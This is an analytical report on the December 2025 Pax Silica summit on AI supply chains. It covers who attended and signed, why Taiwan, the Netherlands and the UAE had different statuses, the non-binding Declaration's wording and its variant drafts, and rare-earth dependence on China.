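# The first Pax Silica summit, Washington, December 2025: participants, proceedings and announced follow-up

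## Why the State Department called the summit, and what records exist

The US State Department hosted the first Pax Silica summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. Seven governments (the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom) signed the Pax Silica Declaration, a non-binding statement of principles on the supply chains behind artificial intelligence. The signing launched Pax Silica, a US-led grouping. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. In a fact sheet quoted by Asia Times, the State Department said its purpose was to "reduce coercive dependencies" and to protect the materials and capabilities that AI depends on. A coercive dependency is reliance on a supplier that could cut off or restrict supply to exert political pressure.

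### The supply chain behind one chip

When officials talk about the AI supply chain, they mean much more than chips. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, convened the summit. In February 2026 he listed the supply chain's layers as energy, minerals, components, machinery, manufacturing, data centres, models and apps, in a conversation that the Washington think tank CSIS published as *Fireside Discussion with Jacob Helberg, Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs* (2026). Together, these layers are often called the technology stack.

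An Nvidia AI processor passes through nearly all of these layers. It starts as silica, the silicon dioxide in quartz. Smelters heat the quartz with carbon in electric furnaces to remove the oxygen, refiners purify the remaining silicon, and wafer makers grow it into a crystal and slice it into thin discs. Nvidia designs the processor but owns no factory, so a manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, prints the circuits onto the disc with lithography machines. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines for the finest patterns. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes ASML's position as a bottleneck. Memory chips from a supplier such as SK Hynix or Samsung in South Korea go into the same package as the processor. An assembler then builds the package into a server, and an operator installs the server in a data centre, where the motors in fans and disk drives contain rare-earth magnets.

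Few companies in the supply chain can see all of it. Helberg said at a January 2026 event, which the Hudson Institute published as *Pax Silica* (2026), that chip designers often have little idea where their minerals come from. They send a design to a manufacturer and receive a product, and the manufacturer deals with the vendors further upstream.

That blindness matters most where the chain has a single point of failure, a stage at which one company or country supplies so much that buyers cannot replace it in time. Governments saw this in April 2025, when China introduced export controls on seven heavy rare earths and on the magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply over the next two months, and some carmakers temporarily cut production or shut plants, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. Rare earths make up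 less than 1 percent of a car's value, by the IEA's estimate, so no one could tell from the car's price that a shortage of them could stop a factory.

In October China added five more elements to its export controls and, for the first time, required licences for goods made in other countries if they contained Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese processing technology. That rule could have affected semiconductors and data centres. In November China suspended the October measures for a year, but the April controls were still in force when the delegations met in Washington. The IEA estimates that the full set of controls would put $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk.

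Chinese export controls have also split the markets for gallium and germanium, which are used in semiconductors. In the spring of 2026, European buyers were paying about five times the Chinese domestic price for gallium and almost three times for germanium, according to the IEA. Opening a new refinery would not solve the problem quickly, because only one or two firms supply the equipment for refining gallium to very high purity.

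### Who controls the rare earths

Helberg summarized this by saying that one player controls 90 percent of rare earths. At CSIS he made the broader claim that one country produces "between 90 and a hundred percent of the world's refined minerals". The first claim is roughly right if it refers to refining, but the second is wrong.

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements that are fairly plentiful in the Earth's crust but rarely occur in deposits rich enough to mine. Separating them is the hardest part of production because they are so similar chemically. A country can therefore mine a lot of ore and still depend on others to process it into usable materials.

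China's share of rare earth mining is large but well below 90 percent. The IEA puts it at 60 percent of world output in 2024, counting only the four elements that matter most for magnets. *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026), the US Geological Survey's annual summary, covers the whole group and puts China's 2025 output at 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes, or about 69 percent. The Chinese figure is the official production quota, which excludes undocumented mining, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

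Helberg's 90 percent figure is consistent with China's share of refining and may come from it. China refined 91 percent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024. Its share of sintered permanent magnets, the main product, was 94 percent, up from about half in 2005. According to IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026), the top supplier's share of rare-earth refining fell from over 90 percent in 2023 to 85 percent in 2025, as new American projects opened and Malaysia produced more. Helberg's figure was therefore a little out of date by the time of the summit.

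The same check does not support the wider claim about all refined minerals. The IEA calculates that, excluding rare earths, the leading refining country for each mineral held an average of 72 percent of the market in 2025, and for nickel that country is Indonesia.

More mines alone would leave most of the dependency in place, because refining lags behind mining. The United States mined 51,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, more than any country except China, yet by Johnston's figures it still relied on net imports for 67 percent of the rare-earth compounds and metals it used. New projects may repeat this pattern. Under the plans the IEA has counted for countries other than the dominant supplier, refineries could handle about two-thirds of the ore those countries' mines are due to produce by 2035, and magnet factories about a third.

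### Helberg's case for a new grouping

The Senate confirmed Helberg in October 2025, about two months before the summit. He had worked at Google, advised Palantir's chief executive, sat on a congressional commission on economic and security relations with China, and founded the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings technology investors together with members of Congress. He had also written a book on technology and geopolitics, *The Wires of War*. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* traces the initiative to his earlier writing, in which he described the decisive contest with China as one over advanced computing, AI, and the tools and supply chains that power them.

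Helberg himself gave a more immediate reason, saying that a tour of seven countries had convinced him that partner governments ranked economic security among their top concerns. The State Department's fact sheet similarly cited "growing demand from partners" for closer technology ties with the United States. The Asia Times columnist who quoted that line did not believe it, and saw the initiative as an attempt to codify an American demand that partners avoid such ties with China. Helberg's account is plausible, since the shutdowns of 2025 probably worried partner governments, but he was describing their reasons for attending as the summit's host.

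By January, Helberg was presenting the initiative as part of President Trump's goal of winning the AI race. He told a Hudson Institute audience that this meant winning on innovation and market share, which he called diffusion, and securing supply chains. He included supply chains because shortages of chips and slow construction would eventually hold back both innovation and diffusion.

Helberg's remarks conflict on how far the summit was about China. In comments to Politico that Asia Times reproduced, he said no existing grouping let countries discuss "how we compete with China in AI". He added that a common approach could block the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, by denying China the chance to buy ports and transport corridors. Weeks later, at Hudson, he said of the supply-chain work that "it's actually not a China strategy, it's an America strategy".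 The fact sheet has a similar line, that the partnership "is not about isolating others". These denials are hard to take at face value, because in the same Hudson conversation Helberg credited China's export controls with finally making companies care about their supply chains. The Korea Times' *US, Korea, other partners sign 'Pax Silica' declaration amid AI race* (2025) also presented the signing as part of Washington's effort to counter China.

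The name suggests larger ambitions. *Pax* is Latin for peace, and the fact sheet refers to both Pax Americana and Pax Romana, historians' term for the long period of relative calm under Roman rule. *Silica* is the raw material of silicon chips. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* notes "a certain irony" in the choice, since *pax* can mean a treaty or compact as well as peace. Unlike the older phrases, Pax Silica names a mineral instead of the power that kept the order, though everyone at the summit must have known that the United States was leading.

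The Minerals Security Partnership, which the Biden administration started in 2022, already did part of this work by bringing governments together to support mining and processing projects outside China. Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative* reported how Helberg distinguished the two at a press briefing on the Wednesday after the summit. He said the older partnership had focused mainly on buyers of critical minerals, whereas Pax Silica involved the countries and companies that manufacture and run the silicon supply chain.

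The contrast is only partial, because manufacturers are the customers for minerals. Helberg made this point at CSIS in February, saying that Washington needed countries with dense manufacturing industries to arrange offtake agreements for its mining investments. In an offtake agreement, a buyer commits in advance to purchase a mine's or plant's future output, and lenders are much more willing to finance a project that has one. Pax Silica was new mostly in its scope, which extended from minerals to chips and data centres, and in its choice of partners by industrial capacity. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* described the older partnership as still active and expanding at the time of the summit.

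### What the records can show

No minutes or full transcript of the summit appear to be public. The available records are documents that different people wrote for different purposes, some of them before the summit began.

The State Department published its announcement and fact sheet on 11 December, the day before the meeting, so they are good evidence of what the organisers intended but not of what happened. The same is true of a short brief that Australian officials prepared in advance, which DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, later released in a 155-page file under freedom-of-information law. The brief confirms that Helberg was convening the summit "with NSC participation", meaning the White House's National Security Council, and lists the other countries invited. The text that follows is redacted, as is most of the rest of the file, chiefly under an exemption for material that could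 damage Australia's foreign relations.

The best source for what the governments agreed is the text that the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the day after the signing as *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). Other versions are in circulation, including one that NE Global called the complete Declaration. That version has a paragraph praising Trump's call for a new economic diplomacy, refers to "coercive dependencies" where the Australian text has "excessive dependencies", and mentions "entities of concern", which the Australian text does not. NE Global did not say where its version came from, and it may be a draft from before the signing. The Australian text should carry more weight because a signatory published it, though as an agreed text it does not show who argued for what.

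Participants' statements add some detail about the day, mostly about their own part in it. MDDI (2025), Singapore's digital development ministry, named the official it had sent, quoted his remarks at the signing ceremony and called the Declaration non-binding. Its one sentence on the discussions mentioned collaboration and investment in the digital economy and opportunities for companies. The statement does not indicate that the event also concerned minerals or export controls.

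Helberg's later briefings are much more detailed, but they give the organiser's version, and press accounts of them do not always agree. Decode39's *Undersecretary Helberg explains Pax Silica and the Indo-Pacific AI play* covers a restricted virtual briefing. It says that few European journalists were invited and that Helberg never mentioned China directly. Kyiv Post reports that he defended the sale of some Nvidia chips to China in his virtual briefing for the foreign press. These may have been separate sessions; if they were the same one, one of the reports is wrong. By the time Helberg spoke at Hudson and CSIS, the group had nine signatories and he was mixing what had happened in December with what he hoped to do next. At Hudson, for example, he talked about members setting caps on their dependency and lowering them over time, but did not say whether anyone had raised the idea at the summit.

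Secondary accounts need checking even on the date and the number of signatories. The Elcano Royal Institute dates the signing to 11 December, the date of the State Department's notices and a separate US-Japan joint statement. The Atlantic Council article says the State Department announced the initiative in December "with eleven nation-state signatories", four more than signed on the day of the signing.

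## Who attended, who signed and who came as a guest

Thirteen parties took part in the summit. Besides the seven signatories, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) came as participants. The State Department listed them alongside the signatories, but neither signed that day. Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy economies, came as guests.

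The list of signatories is well established. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the “Pax Silica Summit”* (2025), gave the same seven names as the Singaporean and Australian statements. It added that Helberg chaired the meeting and that it opened with the signing ceremony. The Korea Times reported that the Netherlands and the UAE took part without joining the Declaration. The evidence for the four guests is a fact sheet on the State Department's Pax Silica webpage, which, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan made 'essential contributions' at Pax Silica summit* (2025), credited them with "guest contributions". The Israeli Prime Minister's Office named its delegation in a statement carried by Israel National News.

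| Party | Status on 12 December 2025 | Named official | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signatory and host | Jacob Helberg, under secretary of state for economic affairs | Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan |
| Japan | Signatory | Akahori Takeshi, senior deputy minister for foreign affairs | Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan |
| South Korea | Signatory | Kim Jina, second vice foreign minister | The Korea Times |
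| Singapore | Signatory | Chng Kai Fong, permanent secretary (development), digital development ministry | MDDI |
| Israel | Signatory | Avi Simhon, director of the National Economic Council; Shmuel Abramson, chief economist at the Finance Ministry; Erez Eskel, head of the National AI Directorate | Israel National News |
| Australia | Signatory | Not identified | Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources |
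| United Kingdom | Signatory | Not identified | Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan |
| Netherlands | Non-signing participant | Not identified | The Korea Times |
| UAE | Non-signing participant | Not identified | The Korea Times |
| Taiwan | Guest | Not identified | Focus Taiwan |
| European Union | Guest | Not identified | Focus Taiwan |
| Canada | Guest | Not identified | Focus Taiwan |
| OECD | Guest | Not identified | Focus Taiwan |

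No public record appears to name the representatives of Australia, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, the UAE or any of the four guests. Japan's foreign ministry published a photograph of Akahori with representatives of the other six signatories, but the caption identifies them only by country. The Israeli statement names three delegates but does not indicate which of them signed.

The identified delegates were deputy ministers, senior civil servants and advisers, with no cabinet ministers among them. That was about the right level for a non-binding text and a host who was an under secretary. When the Netherlands signed in June 2026, it sent its trade minister.

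A news-agency photograph in The Standard's *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China* shows Japan's ambassador, Shigeo Yamada, and Helberg on 11 December signing what was almost certainly the US-Japan joint statement, though the caption calls it the Pax Silica Declaration. The mistaken caption may be one reason some accounts date the Declaration, or even the whole summit, a day early. Benzinga's *US Launches Pax Silica Initiative To Secure AI Supply Chain* (2025), for example, puts the summit on Thursday instead of Friday.

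### How Washington chose the participants

Helberg told foreign reporters the week after the summit that Washington judged potential members on their alignment with US geopolitical priorities and their material contribution to the AI supply chain, Kyiv Post reported. In the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing* (2026), a transcript from 5 January, he listed what each signatory brought: advanced manufacturing in Japan, chip fabrication in South Korea, logistics in Singapore, chip design and cybersecurity in Israel, minerals in Australia and AI research in the United Kingdom.

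These descriptions are slightly oversimplified. *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (Ang, 2025) reports that Singapore makes around 10 percent of the world's chips, so it contributes more than logistics. Malaysia also has a semiconductor industry but was not among the participants.

India's absence drew the most comment. Lokmat Times' *Pax Silica signals US shift from chips to full AI stack* (2025) reported that Helberg denied any link to the US-India trade dispute and called India a "highly strategic potential partner". He said Washington was in almost daily contact with Indian officials, but did not say why they had not come in December.

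Even people who followed the event closely were unclear about what a government gained by signing. Reporters at a December briefing pressed Helberg on what signatories were obliged to do, and he offered little beyond information sharing, according to Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*. *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, a client note by Heidlage and Kolluru for the consultancy BowerGroupAsia, predicted that members would get advanced chips and some relief from export controls. The Declaration does not go that far. Its signatories say they will "endeavor" to give "trusted partners" access to AI technology, and the text does not limit "trusted partners" to governments that signed.

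### Why the lists disagree

The State Department caused some of the confusion. Its notice of 11 December left out the United Kingdom, Taiwan and the OECD, and it listed Canada and the EU without marking them as guests. The fact sheet listed all of them and grouped the four guests separately. It is more reliable than the notice because it agrees with what participants reported afterwards.

The United Kingdom's omission may reflect a late decision. On the day of the summit, *Trump enlists 5 allies to counter China on rare earths and tech* (Kine, 2025) reported that Singapore, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Israel would sign, and did not mention Britain. Yet the State Department seems to have expected the British to attend. A market summary by AllMind, written in the future tense and apparently drawn from department material, lists the United Kingdom among the eight partners. Britain may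 have agreed to come but not yet confirmed that it would sign, which would fit both accounts. A drafting error could also explain the notice. Britain did sign, as the Japanese, Singaporean and Australian governments all confirm.

Israel's status is easier to settle, because three other signatories list it as having signed, Japan's photograph includes Israel's representative, and the Israeli Prime Minister's Office announced that the country had joined. Heidlage and Kolluru told clients that five countries had signed alongside the United States and that Israel, like the Netherlands and the UAE, had only taken part, but they were wrong about Israel. Their note also refers to seven allied nations and then names eight.

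More often, writers have counted participants as signatories. NE Global says representatives of all eight partner countries launched the initiative "by signing the Pax Silica Declaration". ORF America lists the Netherlands among the states at the signing ceremony and says only the UAE took part without signing. The Elcano Royal Institute includes both countries among those that formed the alliance.

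The Dutch trade press made the same mistake. Five days after the summit, van Gerven (2025) reported in *The Netherlands joins US-led push to secure AI and chip supply chains* that the country had joined. The Government of the Netherlands announced its entry as news six months later, in *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026), so the country almost certainly had not joined in December. The UAE's ambassador in Washington also announced his country's entry after the summit, in January 2026.

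The Israeli count of nine countries at the conference covers the United States and its eight partners and leaves out the guests, so it does not create another conflict between the sources.

### The companies in the fact sheet

According to the fact sheet, as relayed by Benzinga, the participating nations "host" companies including Samsung, SK Hynix, ASML, Sony, Hitachi, Fujitsu, the Singaporean state investor Temasek, Google DeepMind, the Emirati investment firm MGX and the mining group Rio Tinto. "Host" refers to where the companies are based. Werner (2025) read it that way in *U.S. Launches Pax Silica Initiative*, calling them companies "linked to participating countries". Some reports of the summit name large companies from the fact sheet as though their executives had attended.

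AllMind's summary, however, called the same companies "participants" and estimated how the news would affect their shares. Australian Mining's *Australia signs key declaration bolstering importance of critical minerals* said that global companies, including Rio Tinto, had attended. It gave no source for this and named no executive.

Australian Mining's sentence is most likely a misreading of the fact sheet, and no solid evidence places any of the listed companies at the summit. The Japanese and Singaporean statements and the press accounts of the Korean and Israeli ones describe a meeting of officials, and none mentions a company taking part. Singapore's statement refers to companies only as a subject of discussion. Helberg told reporters afterwards that the initiative would create direct channels of communication with the firms that run the supply chain, but he was describing how he wanted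 it to work, which isn't evidence about who came on 12 December. A company representative could still have been present without any government mentioning it.

Taiwan's TSMC is missing from the list in all of these reports, a striking omission from a document about the silicon supply chain. The omission follows from the State Department's decision to class Taiwan as a guest, which is the choice that needs explaining. Every company on the list has its base or major operations in one of the eight partner countries, and none represents a guest.

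### Why Taiwan was only a guest

At Helberg's virtual press briefing on 16 December, a reporter from the broadcaster TaiwanPlus asked why Taiwan was not a full member when it was the world's leading supplier of AI chips, according to Chen, Wu and Gorin in *US Says Pax Silica May Add New Partners in Early 2026*. The 11 December notice had not mentioned Taiwan, so anyone who had read only that notice could reasonably have concluded that Washington had left Taiwan out.

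Helberg rejected what he called "misperceptions" that Taiwan had been sidelined. He said that it had accepted a US invitation, contributed a great deal, and joined the discussions on manufacturing and semiconductors. The Taipei Times (2025) quotes him as saying that Taiwan was present in all the sessions "in which one would expect Taiwan to play an important role". This wording suggests that Taiwan's delegate missed some of the meeting. It is unknown whether the other guests also came for selected sessions.

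Helberg said Taiwan was a guest because Washington did not want to duplicate talks already under way. The United States and Taiwan have their own channel for such matters, the Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue. When the reporter asked whether Taiwan could become a full participant, Helberg asked for "a little bit of room to let sensitive conversations unfold on a bilateral basis".

Duplication cannot be the whole reason, because Washington had bilateral arrangements with several governments that signed. It had concluded a joint statement with Japan the day before and already had a critical minerals agreement with Australia. It was still negotiating a separate technology deal with Britain, and in January Helberg described Pax Silica as "slightly different" from that deal because it focused on supply chains. It is hard to see why a parallel negotiation should have been an obstacle for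 Taiwan when it was not one for Britain.

Van Gerven supposed that China's claim to Taiwan was the reason. None of the seven signatories has formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, and a joint declaration by governments would have raised the questions of what to call Taiwan and who could sign for it. Governments have dealt with this before in the World Trade Organization, where Taiwan is a member under a special name alongside all seven signatories. But agreeing on such an arrangement takes time, and some partners may not have wanted to try.

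Heidlage and Kolluru write that their firm's sources indicated that two founding members had asked for Taiwan's participation to be limited. The note does not name the two countries or the sources, and its error about Israel is a reason for caution. Still, the claim would explain why Helberg spoke of sensitive conversations after giving an administrative reason. Concern in Washington or among its partners about China's reaction seems the most likely of the proposed explanations, but no official has confirmed it.

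American officials did not use the categories consistently either. Kyiv Post's report of a briefing it dates to 17 December lists the EU, Canada and the OECD as observers and does not mention Taiwan. By 5 January Helberg was saying that the seven governments had signed "with the participation of the Netherlands, the UAE, and Taiwan", which moved Taiwan up to the same group as the two non-signing participants and left out the EU and Canada. Focus Taiwan (2026) called Taiwan a "non-signatory participant" when the group held its second summit in June.

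Guest status meant different things for different participants. The EU signed in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), so signatories did not have to be states. Heidlage and Kolluru could not explain why Canada, a close US ally with large mineral resources, came only as an observer. Canada was still outside the group in mid-2026, when Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reported criticism of the initiative for leaving Canada out.

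### Why the Netherlands and the UAE did not sign

Neither government appears to have given a public reason for not signing in December. Science|Business asked the Dutch government about Pax Silica in January and received no answer before its deadline. ASML declined to comment. When the Dutch signed, their announcement described the benefits for the country's chip sector and earning power but did not mention the delay.

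The Dutch government may well have been waiting for others in the EU to sign, although this is an inference from the timing. In December the Netherlands would have been the only EU member in the group, but by June it could sign in the same week as the European Commission and Germany. The announcement says that the Commission and other member states also intended to sign soon, and calls this important for the Netherlands because of the EU's role in technology.

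Relations between Washington and Brussels would have given the Dutch grounds to wait. In his January briefing Helberg spoke of "real material policy and philosophical differences" with the EU over software and AI, and criticised its AI Act at length. Julia Hess of the Berlin think tank Interface told Science|Business that the United States was in effect pressing the EU to loosen its rules in order to qualify for the group. Cole Donovan, a former US science diplomat, thought the Europeans might have their own reasons for caution, including the project's "imperial-coded language". Hess and Donovan were discussing the EU as a whole, and neither claimed to know what the Dutch had decided or why. Helberg said he was grateful that the Dutch had taken part, and mentioned the port of Rotterdam as well as ASML.

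The Emirati case looks simpler, because the UAE joined within five weeks. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*, Al Otaiba (2026) presented the decision as reinforcing a principle the two countries already shared, that AI should rest on trust and resilient partnerships. Aletihad (2026) reported that at the signing, the Emirati minister Al Hajeri described his country's foreign policy as "open, balanced and pragmatic".

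Ruben Durante, an economist at the National University of Singapore, suggested to Ang in December that the Netherlands and the UAE formed an "outer ring" of contributors that were perhaps not yet fully aligned with Washington. The UAE's short delay was more likely due to unfinished approvals or a wish for a separate ceremony than to disagreement over the text.

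## What was signed and what was discussed

Officials signed two documents, the US-Japan joint statement on 11 December and the Pax Silica Declaration on 12 December. Both signings took place before the delegations met as a group, so neither document records what they discussed.

### From the Korean talks to the summit

The United States and South Korea held an economic dialogue on 10 December, according to the official readout. But at a briefing for foreign correspondents the week after the summit, covered in The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. State Department*, Helberg said American and Korean officials had met several times on the day before the summit, which would be the 11th. The meetings may have run over two days.

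Helberg said the two sides had talked about energy, including nuclear power and natural gas, but he declined to give details because bilateral discussions were confidential. He described these talks as separate from Pax Silica, so his remarks are not evidence that the summit dealt with nuclear power.

On 11 December Helberg and Japan's ambassador, Shigeo Yamada, signed the US-Japan joint statement. A photo caption in The Standard places them at the Donald J. Trump Institute of Peace, the new name of the US Institute of Peace in Washington. The caption is wrong about which document they were signing, but there is no reason to doubt the location. According to the credit line, the photographer was working for Helberg, so the mistake may have come from Helberg's office.

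*Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is two paragraphs long. The governments recall a recent meeting between Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae and President Trump, and the memorandums on critical minerals, shipbuilding, and science and technology that followed it. They promise to deepen their economic cooperation and raise the possibility of approaching other partners together, in the Indo-Pacific and beyond. Japan also "welcomes and supports" the American initiative and its declaration. The statement includes no new projects or funding. It probably mattered to Washington mainly as an endorsement from the largest Asian economy in the group, a day before anyone signed the Declaration. That would explain why the State Department called the statement a "preamble".

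The Declaration followed on 12 December. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signing ceremony opened the meeting that Helberg chaired. NE Global describes the signing as a separate event and says the summit convened "later in the day". Both accounts put the signing before the discussions, so The Asia Business Daily is misleading when it describes the Declaration as reflecting agreements reached at the meeting.

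The governments had probably settled the wording by the 11th. Japan's copy of the joint statement has the whole Declaration attached, followed by eight blank signature lines. Seven governments signed. The eighth line could mean the organisers had hoped for one more signature, but the lines are set out in pairs, so it may just be there for layout.

No participant's statement identifies the building where the summit met. The Japanese ministry says only that the State Department hosted it, so the summit could have met at the department's headquarters or at the institute for a second day.

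### Why some accounts give the 11th

News on 11 December could have given the impression that the Declaration had already been signed. The State Department published its announcement that day, and Helberg and Yamada signed a document with the Declaration attached. Helberg also spoke to reporters before the main signing. In a report dated Friday the 12th, as carried by Energy Daily, the AFP news agency wrote that the United States had announced a pact "on Thursday" and had signed an agreement with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, but did not give the date of the signing.

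The evidence for the 12th as the signing date is much stronger than the evidence for the announcement date. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources and the Japanese ministry date the signing to the 12th, Singapore gives the same date for the summit, and The Korea Times reported that the countries adopted the text on Friday, which was the 12th. Later writers, including the Elcano Royal Institute, treated the announcement date as the signing date.

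### What the Declaration commits governments to

The Declaration is just under 500 words long and has twelve paragraphs, each of which begins with "we" or soon reaches it. The verb that follows nearly always expresses an opinion or intention: the signatories "recognize", "believe", "encourage", "support", "seek" and "intend". The words "shall" and "agree", which usually mark an obligation in a treaty, do not appear. The closest the text comes to a promise is that the signatories "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology, which commits them at most to trying.

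Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) called the Declaration non-binding, and its text supports that description. It has no provisions on entry into force, withdrawal or disputes. The signatories set no budget or deadline, created no secretariat and gave no one enforcement powers. They also did not attach money from other deals. When a reporter asked Helberg whether Japan's planned $550 billion investment in the United States was connected to Pax Silica, he said it was on a separate track and that he did not expect the two to merge.

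Helberg had nonetheless told Reuters that the Declaration was "meant to be an operational document", a remark quoted in IBTimes UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China*. It is hard to see what is operational about it, since it contains no first task, responsible office or date for the next meeting. The Washington think tank CEPA fairly judged that "commitments to action remain vague". A more practical document could include working groups. The later Pax Silica declaration that the United States and nine partners signed in November 2026 provides for five, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*.

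A non-binding text gives officials an agreed list of subjects to raise with one another and lets the host show that other governments share its view of the problem. Governments can also sign one quickly, often without parliamentary approval.

### The eight layers

The signatories "encourage efforts to partner" on eight layers of the technology stack: energy, mineral refining and processing, transport logistics, advanced manufacturing, computing and semiconductors, networks, frontier foundation models, and software applications and platforms. Frontier foundation models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind the leading chatbots. The list does not exclude projects in other areas.

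The minerals entry covers refining and processing but not mining. That fits the actual shortage, because China's position is strongest in refining, although Australia's main contribution to the group is its mines.

The State Department's advance notice had a shorter list, which omitted models and applications. It named six areas in which participants would look for "flagship projects": energy, minerals, logistics, manufacturing, chips and connectivity. The department did not explain the omission, but the most likely reason is that flagship projects are things governments can help build, such as refineries or data cables. Private companies develop the models, and the leading ones in the group are American. Helberg still included models and apps when he described the supply chain at CSIS in February, so he had not dropped them from the initiative.

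The Declaration names frontier foundation models and calls "trustworthy systems" essential to security and prosperity, but it has no provision on AI safety testing or risk.

### Private money and access to technology

Two of the paragraphs are about companies. The signatories want to mobilise the "creative and financial power of private industry" and to combine the strengths of "strategic companies" from their economies. They also support a shared "ecosystem of AI developers and vendors" that would modernise older industries. They offer these companies no subsidy, loan or guaranteed purchase. The word "incentives" appears once, in a list of areas for "shared efforts" by the governments, with no indication of who would pay for them.

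In the next paragraph, the signatories say they believe economic security requires reducing "excessive dependencies" and finding reliable suppliers "committed to fair market practices". They do not define "excessive", so the phrase could apply to the world's reliance on ASML for lithography machines or on Taiwan for advanced chips, as well as on China for rare earths. The reference to fair market practices narrows it, because Washington aims most of its complaints about unfair practices at China.

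The same paragraph contains a promise to try to provide access to the "full stack" of AI technology. Bhandari (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, reads this as promoting the American technology stack. The text does not specify whose technology it means, and a Korean official could reasonably think of Korean memory chips. But American companies lead in so many layers of the stack that wider access would in practice mean more sales of American chips, cloud services and models. Bhandari is therefore probably right about what Washington wanted from the clause, though other signatories may have understood it differently.

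### Dumping, investment and sensitive technology

The longest paragraph is about "non-market practices", a diplomatic term for state support that lets companies ignore normal commercial limits. It mentions overcapacity and dumping in particular. Overcapacity means factories can produce far more than buyers want at a price that covers costs. Dumping means selling goods abroad for less than they sell for at home or less than they cost to make.

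Both make it harder to build an alternative supply chain. Suppose investors build a rare-earth refinery in Australia, and a state-backed competitor with spare capacity then cuts its prices. The new refinery loses money and may close, and its customers return to the supplier they were trying to leave. Lenders who foresee this may refuse to finance the refinery. The signatories therefore describe coordination as essential "to protect private investment" from such distortions. They do not say what they would coordinate. Tariffs, minimum prices and joint trade complaints would all fit the wording, and each would affect importers and producers differently.

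The text does not name China. Digital Watch's *Nations unite to strengthen AI and chip networks* reported that readers widely took the references to overcapacity and dumping as veiled criticism of China's position. The references seem to fit no other country as well.

Investment security comes up twice. The term usually refers to government checks on foreign investors, such as those trying to buy a chip designer or a port. The signatories intend to strengthen their cooperation in this area but do not propose a common standard for which purchases to block.

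They also "understand the importance" of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The word "respective" means that each government keeps its own rules. The text contains no shared list of controlled goods and does not use the phrase "export controls", though these are the most obvious policies it could cover. This flexibility was convenient for the host, whose own policy was changing. In the week of the summit, as AFP pointed out, Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China, reversing a Biden administration decision. A common policy on chip exports would have been awkward to negotiate that week.

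Towards the end of the text, the signatories say they "seek to build and deploy trusted information networks", including fibre-optic cables and data centres, but they do not define "trusted". In American policy the word generally means that equipment does not come from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, but the text does not require this. Digital Watch wrote that members had "pledged" to build secure networks, although the text states this only as an aim.

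### A sharper version of the text

The version that NE Global printed is useful here, because it shows how much more pointed the Declaration could have been. It differs from the Australian text in more than the word "coercive" and the paragraph about Trump:

| Subject | Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources | NE Global |
|---|---|---|
| Overcapacity | "overcapacity" | "state-backed overcapacity" |
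| Enforcement of national policies | "cooperation on the enforcement" | "coordinating the enforcement" |
| Threats to sensitive technology | "undue access, influence, or control" | The same, "by countries or entities of concern" |
| Non-market policies | No country or group specified | "of third countries" |
| Networks | "trusted information networks" | "only trusted information networks", free from the control of countries of concern |

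If NE Global's version was an earlier draft, the negotiators softened the language about China throughout, keeping the sentence on trusted networks but cutting the words that would have ruled out untrusted ones. There is some evidence that it was a draft. It contains an uncorrected slip, "countries with countries or entities of concern", which a final version would be unlikely to keep. The milder wording also appears in Japan's copy and in the extracts that The Korea Times took from the South Korean foreign ministry's release. It is not known who asked for any changes. CEPA describes the initiative as framed around "countries of concern", a phrase that appears in NE Global's text but not in the one that signatories published.

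The official copies of the Declaration differ in one place. In the sentence on investment security, the Australian copy has "cooperating on", while the copy from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has "enhancing". The copy that the Lithuanian government posted in 2026 also has "enhancing", so this is probably the final wording, and the Australian department may have published a slightly earlier version. NE Global's text also has "cooperating on", which fits that explanation. The difference hardly changes the meaning, since the whole sentence concerns cooperation, but anyone quoting the Declaration should check which copy they are using.

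### What the delegations talked about

Reports of the discussions need more caution than the text of the Declaration, because several describe the plan for the meeting as though it were the outcome. The clearest example is Rillera's *U.S. Launches Pax Silica Initiative to Secure Global AI Supply Chains*, which is dated 11 December, a day before the summit, yet says the summit "concluded with a call to action" on industrial policy and regulation. It also says the participants pledged to pursue joint research and development, but the Declaration contains no such pledge. Rillera cites a press release and seems to have put its plans into the past tense.

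NE Global's account has a similar problem. It reports that participants explored flagship projects in six areas, the same six that the State Department had listed beforehand. This may well be true, but the sentence adds nothing about the day that wasn't already in the department's notice.

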